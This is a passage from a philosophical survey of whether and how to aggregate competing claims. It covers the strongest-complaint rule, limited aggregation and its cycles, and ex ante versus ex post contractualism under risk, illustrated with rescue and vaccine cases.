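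To apply the method to the strongest-complaint rule, we have to count the available options as part of the outcome. Choosing Plan 4 when Plan 3 was available is then a different outcome from choosing Plan 4 when Plan 3 wasn't, and we can rank the two differently. Philosophers now commonly take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, so the definition allows this. If a ranking of outcomes has to be transitive, the method doesn't work for the version that compares options two at a time.

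But we can do the same with almost any theory. We could turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Some philosophers conclude that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is empty. A more cautious conclusion is that two theories can agree on every verdict and disagree about the reasons. Someone who accepts the strongest-complaint rule thinks that Plan 4 is right *because* the strongest complaint against it is weaker than the strongest complaint against any other plan. A ranking built from that verdict can't explain it. So the rule can pass Bykvist's test, but only if we let the value of an outcome depend on more than how people fare in it.

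#### Refusing to combine equality with well-being

Peterson, in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, rejects a different kind of adding. Suppose we can give Alice 100 units of well-being and Bob 50, or give them 60 each. The first outcome has more well-being and the second has more equality. Many egalitarians would weight these two aspects and combine them into one score. Peterson denies that we can reduce them to a single aspect, and concludes that each act is a little bit right and a little bit wrong.

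Peterson's theory is consequentialist, since the status of an act depends only on its consequences. However, he gives up the standard maximising criterion, holding that outcomes have no complete ranking and that rightness comes in degrees. His theory also allows adding well-being across people, since total well-being is one of the aspects in his example. A critic of aggregation could use the same structure but would have to replace total well-being with something else, such as the position of the worst off.

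### Why save two people rather than one?

If we don't add up losses, we need some other reason to save the larger of two groups when everyone faces the same loss. Suppose P1 is drowning on one side of a bay, P2 and P3 are drowning on the other, and we can reach only one side. Someone dies whatever we do, so the two options tie under maximin. Under leximin and the strongest-complaint rule, we should save the two, but only because of how those rules break ties.

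Scanlon and Frances Kamm have each defended a tie-breaking argument for this verdict. On Scanlon's version, the claims of P1 and P2 balance each other. If we went on treating the case as a tie after P3 appeared, we would be acting as if P3 weren't there, and P3 could reasonably object to that. Gustafsson sets out Kamm's version, which she calls the Argument for Best Outcomes:

1. Saving only P1 is exactly as good as saving only P2, because the two outcomes differ only in who is in which position.
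2. Saving P2 and P3 is better than saving only P2, because it is better for P3 and worse for nobody.
3. So saving P2 and P3 is better than saving only P1.

Michael Otsuka objects that the argument implicitly relies on balancing combined claims. His worry is that P3's claim, which on its own is no stronger than P1's, tips the balance only because P2's claim is already on the same side. Gustafsson replies that no step relies on a combined claim. The first step matches one person's gain with one other person's equal loss, and the second compares each person's position only with their own position in the other outcome. Jens Timmermann objects that the principles behind these steps combine claims when taken together, even if neither does so alone. Gustafsson answers that each principle justifies its own step, and that no evaluation needs both at once.

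I find nothing hidden in the steps as Gustafsson states them, but the first premise is open to doubt.

Gustafsson himself notes that we would be just as impartial if we regarded saving P1 and saving P2 as incomparable instead of equally good. Taurek could take that view, and the conclusion would then not follow, because improving one of two incomparable outcomes need not make it better than the other.

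Exact equality also means that a very small benefit can break a tie. Suppose P3 isn't drowning but has a sore throat, which we can cure only if we go to P2's side of the bay. By the same three steps, saving P2 and curing the sore throat is better than saving P1, so a maximiser must not toss a coin to choose between P1 and P2. Leximin and the strongest-complaint rule have the same implication. Many people who want to save the greater number will not want who lives to depend on a sore throat.

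A weighted lottery, which gives each group a chance in proportion to its size, is a compromise between tossing a coin and always saving the larger group. Timmermann's "individualist lottery" produces the same odds without anyone counting the groups. We draw one name at random, save that person, and then save anyone else we can along with them. In Taurek's drug case, David would have a one in six chance and the other five would have five in six. Either lottery would save 4⅓ people on average, compared with three for a coin toss.

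Parfit objected that flipping a coin loses too many lives. This objection is much weaker against the weighted lottery. When one person is up against a group of *n*, an average of (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) more lives would be lost than if we always saved the group, which is less than one life however large the group is. It is still hard to accept that an unlucky draw could have us let a million people die to save one. Maximising consequentialists who think it better to save the larger group also have no reason to hold the lottery, unless they count the fairness of giving everyone a chance as part of the outcome.

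### The dilemma of the two tyrannies

Even if we can deal with equal claims, we still have to decide how much priority to give the worst off over larger numbers of better-off people. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* describes two extremes. One is the tyranny of aggregation, where tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. The other is the tyranny of non-aggregation, where a tiny gain to the worst off justifies substantial losses for any number of well-off people. Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) put such choices to people in a questionnaire, reported in *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics*, and a majority rejected both tyrannies.

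It is surprisingly hard to avoid both. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that no ranking of outcomes meets all four of these conditions:

- **Some priority that doesn't depend on numbers.** When the worst off are poor enough and the best off rich enough, then for any gain to one of the worst off, there is some loss so small that it is worth imposing on all of the best off, however many there are. This applies only while the person who gains remains poor and below average, and the people who lose remain rich.
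- **Some aggregation.** In any large enough population, it is an improvement if one person loses a small enough amount and everyone else gains a large enough amount.
- **Replication invariance.** If we copy everyone in two outcomes the same number of times, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same.
- **No cycles.** If each outcome in a series is better than the one before, the first is not better than the last.

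Their example shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose a gain of 3 for one poor person is worth a loss of 1 for every rich person. We start with 100 poor people at 0 and 400 rich people at 200. We raise one poor person to 3 and take 1 from each rich person, then repeat this for each of the other poor people. At the end, the poor have 3 each and the rich have 100 each. Every step was an improvement, but the total has fallen from 80,000 to 40,300.

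Suppose that, in a population of five, a loss of 3 for one person is small enough, and a gain of 100 for each of the others large enough, to satisfy the aggregation condition. Then (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100). If we copy everyone a hundred times, these two outcomes become the starting point and the end point of the hundred steps. So the starting point is better than the end point, even though every step was an improvement.

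We can't avoid the problem just by moving from the axiology to the criterion of rightness. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove a parallel result about which acts are permissible, assuming that every choice contains at least one permissible option. We have to give up or weaken one of the conditions, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

#### Giving up replication invariance

The geometric Gini orders people from best off to worst off, weights their welfare by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds up the results. The worst-off person's weight is greater than everyone else's combined, so a gain to that person outweighs an equal loss to each of the others. This ranking satisfies every condition except replication invariance. With two people, (3, 10) scores 16 and (5, 5) scores 15. If we copy everyone once, the more equal outcome scores higher, by 75 to 66, and it is hard to see why doubling the population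 should reverse the ranking.

Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, finds a further problem with rankings of this type. Even if each person's weight is only 1 per cent smaller than the next worse-off person's, the better-off people in a large population hardly count. In one of his examples, which uses square roots of well-being, an outcome in which a million people have 100 each ranks above one in which one person has 90, 999 have 100 and 999,000 have 300.

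Sakamoto also proves that dropping replication invariance is not always enough. Suppose that large gains for some fixed number of people, say a thousand, outweigh one person's small loss in any larger population. Even without replication invariance, this conflicts with a minimal priority for the worst off if we accept that an outcome is better when it is better for everyone. The conflict disappears if the gains must instead go to a fixed percentage of the population. Sakamoto offers a ranking that satisfies both this weaker condition and the minimal priority. It takes average well-being and subtracts the total amount by which people fall below a poverty line, with a weight on each. But he admits that this ranking can permit a great sacrifice. With a poverty line of 0, a weight of 0.8 on the average and 0.2 on the shortfall, a large society is better if one person has −100 and everyone else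 200 (a score of about 140) than if that person has 0 and everyone else 100 (about 80).

#### Weakening the other conditions

We could also give up aggregation between people on different sides of a poverty line. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe rankings on which we first minimise the total priority-weighted shortfall below the line, and use benefits above it only to break ties. Such a ranking is transitive and unaffected by copying, so it fits easily into a maximising theory. But we still add up shortfalls among the poor. The ranking also implies that, if only one person is slightly below the line, we should reduce everyone else from great wealth to the line to give that person a trivial benefit.

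Alternatively, we could require priority for the worst off only when there are exactly two options. The strongest-complaint rule then satisfies all the conditions on permissible acts, but it violates Alpha, as it did when the town lost Plan 3. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that requiring Alpha as well brings the impossibility back.

Someone who rejects all of these has to accept one of the tyrannies. Sakamoto shows that one non-aggregative condition, together with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance, implies leximin for any fixed population. The condition is that for *any* gain to one person, rich or poor, there is some smaller loss that we may impose on any number of people who remain better off than that person.

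### Utilitarian verdicts without sums

Gustafsson argues that utilitarians can keep all their verdicts and still meet the demand that no justification rely on comparisons with a group's combined claims or well-being.

The Argument for Best Outcomes works only when the competing claims are equally strong. It can't show, for example, that it is better for two people to get 3 units each than for one person to get 4. Gustafsson therefore adds a principle called Supervenience on Individual Stakes. Suppose that each person would gain or lose exactly as much in moving from outcome A to outcome B as in moving from outcome C to outcome D. Then A and B are equally good if and only if C and D are equally good.

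| | Ana | Boris | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Outcome 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Outcome 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The argument then runs:

1. Outcomes 3 and 4 are equally good, because Ana and Boris have only swapped places.
2. Between Outcomes 1 and 2, Ana loses 2, Boris gains 2 and Carla is unaffected, just as between Outcomes 3 and 4. So Outcomes 1 and 2 are equally good.
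3. Outcomes 2 and 4 are equally good, because Ana and Carla have only swapped places.
4. Outcome 5 is better than Outcome 4, because it is better for Boris and Carla and no worse for Ana.
5. So, by transitivity, Outcome 5 is better than Outcome 1.

No step depends on a comparison with the combined well-being of Boris and Carla. Gustafsson proves that for any fixed, finite population of at least two people, these principles together are equivalent to ranking outcomes by total well-being. They therefore imply that enough mild headaches are worse than a death.

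Critics who object only to comparing individuals with groups have no objection left to these rankings. To resist them, critics must reject one of the principles. Supporters of leximin, like anyone else who cares about the worst off, will reject Supervenience on Individual Stakes. If two people go from (2, 2) to (1, 3), one loses 1 and the other gains 1, exactly as when they go from (2, 1) to (1, 2). But only the first move lowers the worst position. Gustafsson accepts that his principle is controversial for this reason and claims only that it doesn't aggregate. The principle closely resembles the assumption from which d'Aspremont and Gevers derive utilitarianism, that we can compare people's gains but not their levels. They treat that assumption as a limit on what we can know, whereas Gustafsson's principle makes differences in level morally irrelevant even when we know them.

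Someone who cares about the largest individual loss can accept Supervenience on Individual Stakes but has to reject transitivity. Outcomes 1 and 2 tie because the largest loss is 2 whichever we choose, and Outcomes 2 and 4 tie for the same reason. Yet Outcome 1 is better than Outcome 4, because Ana would lose 4 if we chose Outcome 4, while Boris and Carla would lose only 2 each if we chose Outcome 1. The ranking becomes a cycle if Ana has 3.9 in Outcome 1 and everyone has 0.1 more in Outcome 4. Outcome 4 then beats Outcome 2, Outcome 2 beats Outcome 1, and Outcome 1 beats Outcome 4.

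## Can aggregation be limited to harms of similar size?

Many people think that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but that no number of mild headaches can. Utilitarianism implies that enough of either harm can outweigh the death, while leximin implies that no number of either can. Limited aggregation fits both judgments, because it allows weaker claims to add up against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. Scanlon and Kamm have each defended a version, and Voorhoeve (2014) turned the idea into a procedure in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*

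Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent gave this pair of answers, 31 per cent thought that one death outweighs any number of cases of either harm, and 4 per cent thought that enough cases of either could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve warns that the sample isn't representative, and that people interested in aggregation were probably more likely to respond.

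### Measure, discard, add

Voorhoeve's procedure has five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to our help.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from our help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
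5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

In Scanlon's case, a viewer's claim to fifteen minutes of football is far too weak compared with Jones's claim, so we discard it however many viewers there are. The same procedure applies if we can either save P1 or save P2 and cure a sore throat. The sore throat is irrelevant compared with a death, so the two options tie.

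Voorhoeve presents the view as a compromise between two ways of treating people as equals. We can give the same weight to every claim of the same strength and add them up, or we can compare claims one pair at a time and always satisfy the strongest. He thinks we should add, unless this takes us too far from what the pairwise comparisons support. To decide how far is too far, he asks what people could reasonably want from their own point of view:

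1. People may give their own interests some extra weight, but only up to a point.
2. Suppose a man owns a medicine that will save him from paraplegia. A stranger will die without it, and nobody else can help. It would be admirable to give the medicine away, but he may keep it.
3. If the man faced only a headache, he would have to give it away.
4. So we can sympathise with someone who wants to put their own legs before a stranger's life, but not with someone who wants to put their own headache first.
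5. A claim is relevant if and only if we can sympathise, in this sense, with wanting to put it before the strongest competing claim.

Taurek also started from what a person may do with his own medicine, and Parfit objected that this person's permission to favour himself doesn't extend to a stranger. Voorhoeve can accept this, because he uses the permission only to decide which claims count, not to show that a third party may favour anyone. But it isn't obvious that the permission should decide even which claims count. If each of a million people with headaches ought to give way to one dying person, it follows that no single headache outweighs the death. Utilitarians already accept this, but think that a million headaches together may outweigh the death.

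John Halstead makes a similar objection, and adds that the compromise looks designed to produce the verdicts Voorhoeve wants. Voorhoeve replies that he is assuming pairwise comparison has some force, not trying to justify it from scratch. He uses the test of sympathy to find out when ignoring it would be especially serious. He also thinks a principle can legitimately gain support from the verdicts it explains. This is a reasonable reply to someone who is drawn to both approaches, but it gives a convinced utilitarian no reason to change their mind.

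The test also depends on how far people may favour themselves. Someone who thinks we may buy concert tickets with money that could have saved a life may have to count fairly trivial claims as relevant. Voorhoeve's test involves one stranger whom nobody else can help. Most people are stricter about such cases, but they will still disagree about where to draw the line.

Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems treat minor ailments all the time, and hardly anyone protests. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments sometimes become dangerous, and that taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a system that covers them, in which case treating a cold takes nothing away from dying patients. There was a public outcry when the two did compete in Oregon. In 1990, officials planning the state's Medicaid programme, which provides health care for the poor, ranked tooth capping above treatment for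 fatal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective. However, someone who never aggregates would have protested too, so the outcry is evidence against unlimited aggregation but doesn't specifically support Voorhoeve's compromise.

### A life, five legs and twenty-five fingers

Suppose we can rescue only one of three groups.

| Option | Whom we save | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
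| A | 1 person from death | 100 | 100 |
| B | 5 people from losing a leg | 30 | 150 |
| C | 25 people from losing a finger | 8 | 200 |

A leg is relevant to a life, and a finger is relevant to a leg, but a finger is not relevant to a life. If we take the options two at a time, we get:

- **A or B:** B, because 150 is more than 100.
- **B or C:** C, because 200 is more than 150.
- **A or C:** A, because the fingers don't count.

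Each option loses to another, so the verdicts form a cycle. Voorhoeve's procedure still gives an answer when all three options are available. The strongest claim competing with the fingers is the claim to life, so we discard the fingers and choose B. But if A becomes unavailable, the fingers count again and we should choose C. Like the strongest-complaint rule, the procedure violates Alpha, because removing one option changes the verdict on the others. Philosophers call this contraction inconsistency.

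No ranking of A, B and C could produce these choices. If B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A, yet we should choose A over C. B would also have to be better than C when A is available and worse when it isn't. So a maximiser can't simply replace total well-being with limited aggregation, as they could with leximin.

They could keep a single ranking by giving up one of the three pairwise verdicts. Suppose we cap the combined importance of fingers below 100, as we did earlier with the badness of headaches. One life then outweighs any number of fingers, but five legs do too, so C no longer beats B. Alternatively, they could apply limited aggregation to the goodness of outcomes and deny that "better than" is transitive, an option that Larry Temkin takes seriously. But then, as with Norcross's runaway trolley, none of the three options is permissible when all are available.

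We can also preserve transitivity by describing the options more finely, and Tomlin (2017) notes in *On Limited Aggregation* that Voorhoeve does this. Saving fingers while someone we could have saved dies is a different option from saving fingers when no life is at stake. If we value the first at 0 and the second at 200, and keep B at 150 and A at 100, maximising gives the right answer in all four choices. But the value of saving 25 fingers now depends on what else we could have done, and the ranking reproduces the choices without explaining them, as it did with the strongest-complaint rule.

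Tomlin thinks cycles in what we ought to choose are much less troubling than cycles in what is better, and he argues that even utilitarians face cycles of choice. Suppose we must give some good to one of three people. Everyone else would be happiest if Ana got it and least happy if Carla did, but Carla would be miserable if she lost to Ana. If only two people are candidates at a time, a utilitarian may have to choose Ana over Boris, Boris over Carla and Carla over Ana. The utilitarian will say that giving the good to Ana is a different option when it makes Carla miserable. Voorhoeve likewise says that saving fingers is a different option when someone could have been rescued from death, so the question is whether that difference matters morally.

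#### Why look for someone we won't save?

Alastair Norcross, Parfit and Halstead have all argued that the availability of an option we won't take can't matter in this way. Suppose we know that we can save either the legs or the fingers, but aren't sure whether we could save the dying person instead. On Voorhoeve's view, we should try to find out, even though we won't save that person either way. His view also implies that we respect what the dying person has at stake by saving other people's legs, which seems an odd form of respect.

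Voorhoeve replies with an example about a spare room. You could take in an asylum seeker for several months, but it would disrupt your life, and you are permitted to live alone instead. Then an old friend asks to stay for just as long, and you once promised he could. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to take in the asylum seeker, because that does much more good. If you have to give up your privacy anyway, you would rather help the asylum seeker, so you do.

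The friend's request makes living alone impermissible, even though you don't let him stay. If you had forgotten whether he asked, you would have a reason to check. Voorhoeve thinks the dying person's claim works the same way. It would be disrespectful to let them die to save other people's fingers, but not to save other people's legs.

The example shows that an option we reject can make a moral difference to the others. Living alone becomes wrong because your privacy can excuse you from helping a stranger but not from keeping a promise. It is less clear that a rejected option makes a difference in the rescue case, where the rescuer has no private interest at stake and every claim belongs to someone who needs help. Voorhoeve must therefore rely on the idea that saving the fingers would disrespect the dying person, which his critics doubt. Still, they can't dismiss the pattern as irrational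 in itself without also rejecting some ordinary judgments about promises.

### When each group contains different claims

Tomlin finds such replies convincing, but thinks limited aggregation has worse problems when the members of a group don't all have equally strong claims. Voorhoeve set these cases aside for simplicity. We can't do so in practice, because even patients with the same condition are affected to different degrees.

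The difficulty is in the fourth step, where we compare a claim with the strongest one it competes with. Suppose we can help people on only one side of a bay. A dying person and some people who could lose a finger are on one side, and people who could lose a leg are on the other. The finger claims don't compete with the dying person's claim, since we can meet both together. Tomlin objects to two ways of judging whether the finger claims are relevant. Anchor by Competition compares them with the leg claims across the bay, and Anchor by Strength compares them with the strongest claim overall, which here is the dying person's.

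Suppose we can save either one life (100) or four legs (120). Under **Anchor by Competition**, we should save the legs. Now three people who could each lose a finger join each side. The three on the dying person's side count because they compete only with legs and fingers, while the three on the other side don't count because they compete with a life. The totals are now 124 and 120, so we should switch to the dying person's side, although we added the same claims to both sides. We should still switch even if a billion people who could each lose a finger, rather than three, joined the side with the legs.

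Tomlin calls this a kind of moral alchemy. The four legs outweigh the life and the billion fingers outweigh the three, yet the life and three fingers together outweigh the four legs and billion fingers together. Voorhoeve's appeal to respect doesn't help, because letting the person die to save four legs wasn't disrespectful, and it is hard to see how also saving a billion fingers could make it so.

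**Anchor by Strength** treats equal claims equally, but adding a claim to a group can weaken the case for helping that group. A lifeboat crew must choose between saving 25 fingers (claims totalling 200) and five legs (150), and heads for the fingers. On the way, they learn that someone in the same group is dying and can also be saved, which gives them even more reason to keep going. Under Anchor by Strength, however, the fingers are no longer relevant because a life is at stake. The totals are now 100 for the dying person's group and 150 for the legs, so the crew should turn around.

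In the earlier cycle, the dying person was in a separate group, so saving the fingers meant leaving that person to die. Here the crew would save both the dying person and the fingers. Turning away from someone because they are in greater danger can't be a way of respecting them. Tomlin concludes that this version violates the very plausible principle that adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worth saving compared with a fixed alternative.

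#### Letting weak claims cancel other weak claims

Victor Tadros proposes a version that handles both cases in *Localized Restricted Aggregation* (2019). On his view, small harms can't count against saving someone from a much larger harm, but they can counterbalance the other reasons we have for saving that person. When a billion fingers are added to the four legs, they can't count against the life, but they can cancel the three fingers on the same side as the life. That leaves four legs against one life, and we save the legs. In the lifeboat case, the 25 fingers count against the legs, whoever else is in their group, so the crew keeps going.

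Tadros's proposal allows a claim to be relevant to one competing claim and irrelevant to another, so the strongest claim no longer determines which other claims count. But we then have to decide which claims should cancel which, and that decision can change whom we save.

### Putting two choices together

*Always Aggregate* (Horton 2018) presents this as a dilemma for every version of limited aggregation. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) sets out the argument with hospital ward cases, which we can again adapt to our figures.

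Suppose a death counts for 100, a lost leg for 30 and a lost finger for 8. A hospital can send its resources to a ward with one dying patient or to a ward where 1,000 patients could each lose a finger. It should choose the dying patient. Before it does, 100 patients who could each lose a leg join the dying patient's ward, and five join the other. If we match the strongest claims first, the five legs (150) outweigh the life (100), and the 1,000 fingers (8,000) outweigh the 100 legs (3,000). The hospital should then switch to the ward with the fingers, although the dying patient's ward received twenty times as many new patients. Tadros's view seems to have the same result if we let the fingers cancel the 100 legs, which leaves only the five legs and the life to compare.

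Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable view can imply this. So the hospital should save the life and 100 legs, and not the five legs and 1,000 fingers. But consider what it should do if it faces the same claims in smaller choices:

| Choice | Which to save |
|---|---|
| 1 life or 5 legs | 5 legs |
| 100 legs or 1,000 fingers | 1,000 fingers |
| 1 life or 1,000 fingers | 1 life |
| 100 legs or 5 legs | 100 legs |

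Under limited aggregation, the hospital should save the five legs and the 1,000 fingers in the first two rows. But if both of these groups are in one ward and the groups they were compared with are in another, the hospital should save the second ward. Horton finds this unacceptable because it violates the principle that if A is preferable to B, and C to D, then A and C together are preferable to B and D together.

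Hart points out that supporters of limited aggregation must violate this principle. In the last two rows, the life and the 100 legs win. Whichever ward the hospital saves after the merger, it will save those who lost in two of the smaller choices. A utilitarian avoids the conflict by saving the fingers in the third row, where the totals are 8,000 and 100.

Hart argues that supporters of limited aggregation have to give up the principle anyway, so they should at least avoid the absurd switch between wards. He proposes Match by Closeness, a rule that matches each claim, where possible, with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. The five legs then cancel five of the 100 legs instead of counting against the life. Nothing else can outweigh the life, so the fingers stay irrelevant and the hospital saves the dying patient's ward. Hart thinks this also gives people a better explanation, since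 it is easier to accept losing a leg because the hospital was saving other people's legs than because it was saving fingers.

Match by Closeness gives the intuitive answers in both of Tomlin's cases, but it has a surprising implication in a similar one. Suppose we are about to save five people from losing a leg instead of saving one person's life. Two people who could each lose a leg then join the dying person, and a billion people who could each lose a finger join the five. The two legs cancel two of the five, the remaining three (90) can't outweigh the life (100), and the fingers don't count. Match by Closeness therefore implies that we should switch to saving the dying person's group, although a billion fingers would easily outweigh two legs on their own. A supporter can reply that once a life is at stake and we set the fingers aside, the dying person's group has a total of 160 and the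 other group has 150. Anyone who finds that reply unconvincing probably doubts that we should ever set the fingers aside.

#### How many choices are there?

Horton develops his objection with an example about buttons. One pair of buttons lets us save either the life or the five legs, and another lets us save either the 100 legs or the 1,000 fingers. If we can't reach both pairs at once, we seem to face two choices and should save the five legs and then the fingers. If our arms were slightly longer, we could press one button from each pair at the same time and save the life and the 100 legs. It would be absurd for the right choice to depend on the length of our arms.

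Hart agrees that it would be, but denies that his view implies it. When hospital wards merge, saving the five legs commits the hospital to saving the fingers too. With the buttons, however, we can combine any option from the first pair with any option from the second. Hart therefore thinks we should treat the pairs as two choices, even if we can press a button from each at once. If pressing one button disabled a button in the other pair, the choices would depend on each other, and he thinks we should then treat them as one.

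This deals with arm length, but Hart needs a reason to keep the choices separate that goes beyond avoiding the problem. If we treat the buttons as one choice among four combinations, the cycle comes back:

- Five legs and 1,000 fingers beat five legs and 100 legs, because the fingers outweigh the 100 legs.
- Five legs and 100 legs beat the life and 100 legs, because the five legs outweigh the life.
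- The life and 100 legs beat five legs and 1,000 fingers, on Match by Closeness.

Someone who ranks whole outcomes can't avoid this by treating the choice as two separate choices, because each combination of buttons leads to one outcome, and that outcome's value shouldn't depend on how we count the choices.

#### One choice after another

Horton has also argued that limited aggregation goes wrong when we face risks and make several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the argument doesn't depend on risk. Limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles about choices over time.

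The choice between the life, the legs and the fingers shows how time can matter. When we can reach all three groups, we choose the legs and set off. After an hour, we are too far away to save the dying person, but can still turn towards the fingers. If we apply Voorhoeve's procedure to the two remaining options, we should turn. We would then save 25 fingers after letting someone die whom we could have saved, although the procedure ruled out that result at the start.

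A supporter of limited aggregation could say that the dying person's claim still counts, because we had the chance to satisfy it and gave it up for the legs, so we should keep going. But a second crew that reaches the same spot without ever having had that chance should rescue the fingers instead, although the same people are in the same danger and both crews have the same options left. Wu defends limited aggregation by rejecting the principles of choice over time that Horton's argument relies on, partly because they also conflict with common intuitions about when we may favour our own interests. To give both crews the right instructions, a maximiser has to count the chances they have passed up as part of the outcome.

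Kowalczyk's *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (2024) builds another puzzle from the same kind of cycle. In this puzzle, the rescuer doesn't know which two of three islands are within reach.

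## What changes when harms are only probable?

Kowalczyk's rescuer doesn't know which islands are within reach. Real decisions are nearly always uncertain, and this creates a further problem for critics of aggregation. A one-in-a-million risk of death gives a person only a weak claim, since people run risks of that size for small conveniences. But if a million people each run it, somebody will probably die, and that person has a strong claim. Critics disagree about whether the million weak claims or the one strong claim should decide the case.

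Suppose a health service can give a million people a pill that cures a mild headache but exposes each of them to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. A cured headache adds 1 unit of well-being, and a death loses 100,000. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The chance that nobody dies is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent.

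On an **ex ante** view, the strength of a person's claim depends on their prospects before we act. On an **ex post** view, it depends on how people end up, even if we can't yet tell who will end up where.

| View | In favour of the pill | Against the pill | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | A million cures, worth 1,000,000 | One expected death, costing 100,000 | Give it |
| Ex ante claims | Each person expects to gain 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | Nobody expects to lose | Give it |
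| Ex post claims | No claim is stronger than 1 | Whoever fares worst has a claim of about 63,000 | Don't give it |

The figure of 63,000 is the loss from a death, discounted for the 37 per cent chance that nobody dies. Under the version of ex post contractualism that Zameska describes, we would count that loss in full, whatever its probability.

The expected sum and the ex ante view agree here because the people at risk are also the people who benefit. Now suppose we could cure ten other people's headaches by exposing the million to the same risk. Judged by the expected sum, we should not do this, because the expected harm is 100,000 and the benefit is only 10. But each of the ten has a claim of 1, while each of the million has a claim of only 0.1. Someone who takes the ex ante view and compares claims only one pair at a time has to cure the ten headaches, even though the expected number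 of deaths is one.

### Frick's vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

- **Vaccine 1** saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- **Vaccine 2** gives each child an independent 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed, and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.
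- **Vaccine 3** saves 999,000 children unharmed and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom we can already identify.

Both views favour Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, because the doomed children's complaints are much stronger than anyone's complaint about a paralysed leg. They disagree about Vaccines 1 and 2. We can expect about a thousand deaths under Vaccine 2 and be practically certain of at least one, so the ex post view favours Vaccine 1. On the ex ante view, each child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, so this view favours Vaccine 2.

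Frick argues from the case of a single child. Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10 to Ann, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Her expected well-being is 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2, so if she were the only child, we would give her Vaccine 2. The same reasoning applies to each of the others. If we choose Vaccine 2, we can justify our choice to every child, including whoever dies, as the best for them given what we knew, which we couldn't do if we chose Vaccine 1. This argument relies on **ex ante Pareto**, the principle that if one option gives everyone higher expected well-being than any other option does, we should choose it.

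Frick also objects that the ex post view treats Vaccines 2 and 3 alike. With Vaccine 2, we know that someone will die, but not who. With Vaccine 3, we know who will die, and Frick thinks that this person has a special complaint.

Supporters of the ex post view can reply that Vaccine 2 turns out not to have been in the interests of the children who die, and that these children's actual interests may matter more than their interests as they seemed to us beforehand. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, finds this reply reasonable, though he rejects the view. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, suggests that the two views suit different cases. He thinks we should judge cases ex ante when people whose claims might conflict afterwards have a duty to waive them for the sake of others.

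### Victims we can't identify

Rüger finds the argument about Ann seductive but thinks contractualists should reject it. Suppose we tested the children and found exactly 1,000 for whom Vaccine 3 won't work, but then lost the records. Every child now has the same 99.9 per cent chance of survival as with Vaccine 2, so on the ex ante view we may use Vaccine 3 after all, even though losing the records changed neither the vaccine nor which children it won't work for.

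In another of Rüger's cases, a villain holds twenty-six hostages in separate boxes and will kill them all unless we choose where he shoots. He can shoot at one box of ordinary glass, killing Zeta, or at the other twenty-five, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the people inside. Disfigurement lowers a person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. Critics of aggregation would save Zeta.

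If the boxes are opaque, however, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Their expected well-being is then 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, if the villain shoots at that box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so letting Zeta die is in everyone's ex ante interest. With only nineteen people in the thicker boxes, saving her would be in everyone's ex ante interest, although each person would stand to suffer the same harm as before.

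Rüger calls this interpersonal aggregation, whereas Frick says he counts the numbers without aggregating. On Gustafsson's definition, Frick is right, because each hostage compares only their own prospects and nobody relies on a group's combined claims. Taurek similarly let numbers matter in a case where none of the islanders knew where they would be when the volcano erupted. But this won't reassure someone who objects to aggregation because it lets one person die to spare others a much smaller harm.

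When people's prospects conflict, the ex ante view has the opposite problem and can give too little weight to the number of people affected. Suppose we can spend money either on rescuing a trapped miner or on safety work that would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because we would clearly do so if the safety work benefited only one other miner, and that miner's claim doesn't get any stronger when 99 others have the same claim.

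With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that the ex ante view then goes too far. He proposes supplementing it with reasons based on the effects on people's well-being. Rüger replies that supporters of the ex post view could avoid their theory's unwelcome verdicts in the same way.

Francis raises a further difficulty with this solution. He compares preventing one Californian's death with preventing the deaths of 800 people who will be chosen by lottery from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker's risk is 1 in 10,000, but Francis thinks we should obviously save the 800. Frick's additional reasons can explain why. But if we add those reasons up without limit, enough headaches will again outweigh a death. Frick therefore needs a version of limited aggregation that works for risks, and Francis argues that such a version would make the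 ex ante claims unnecessary.

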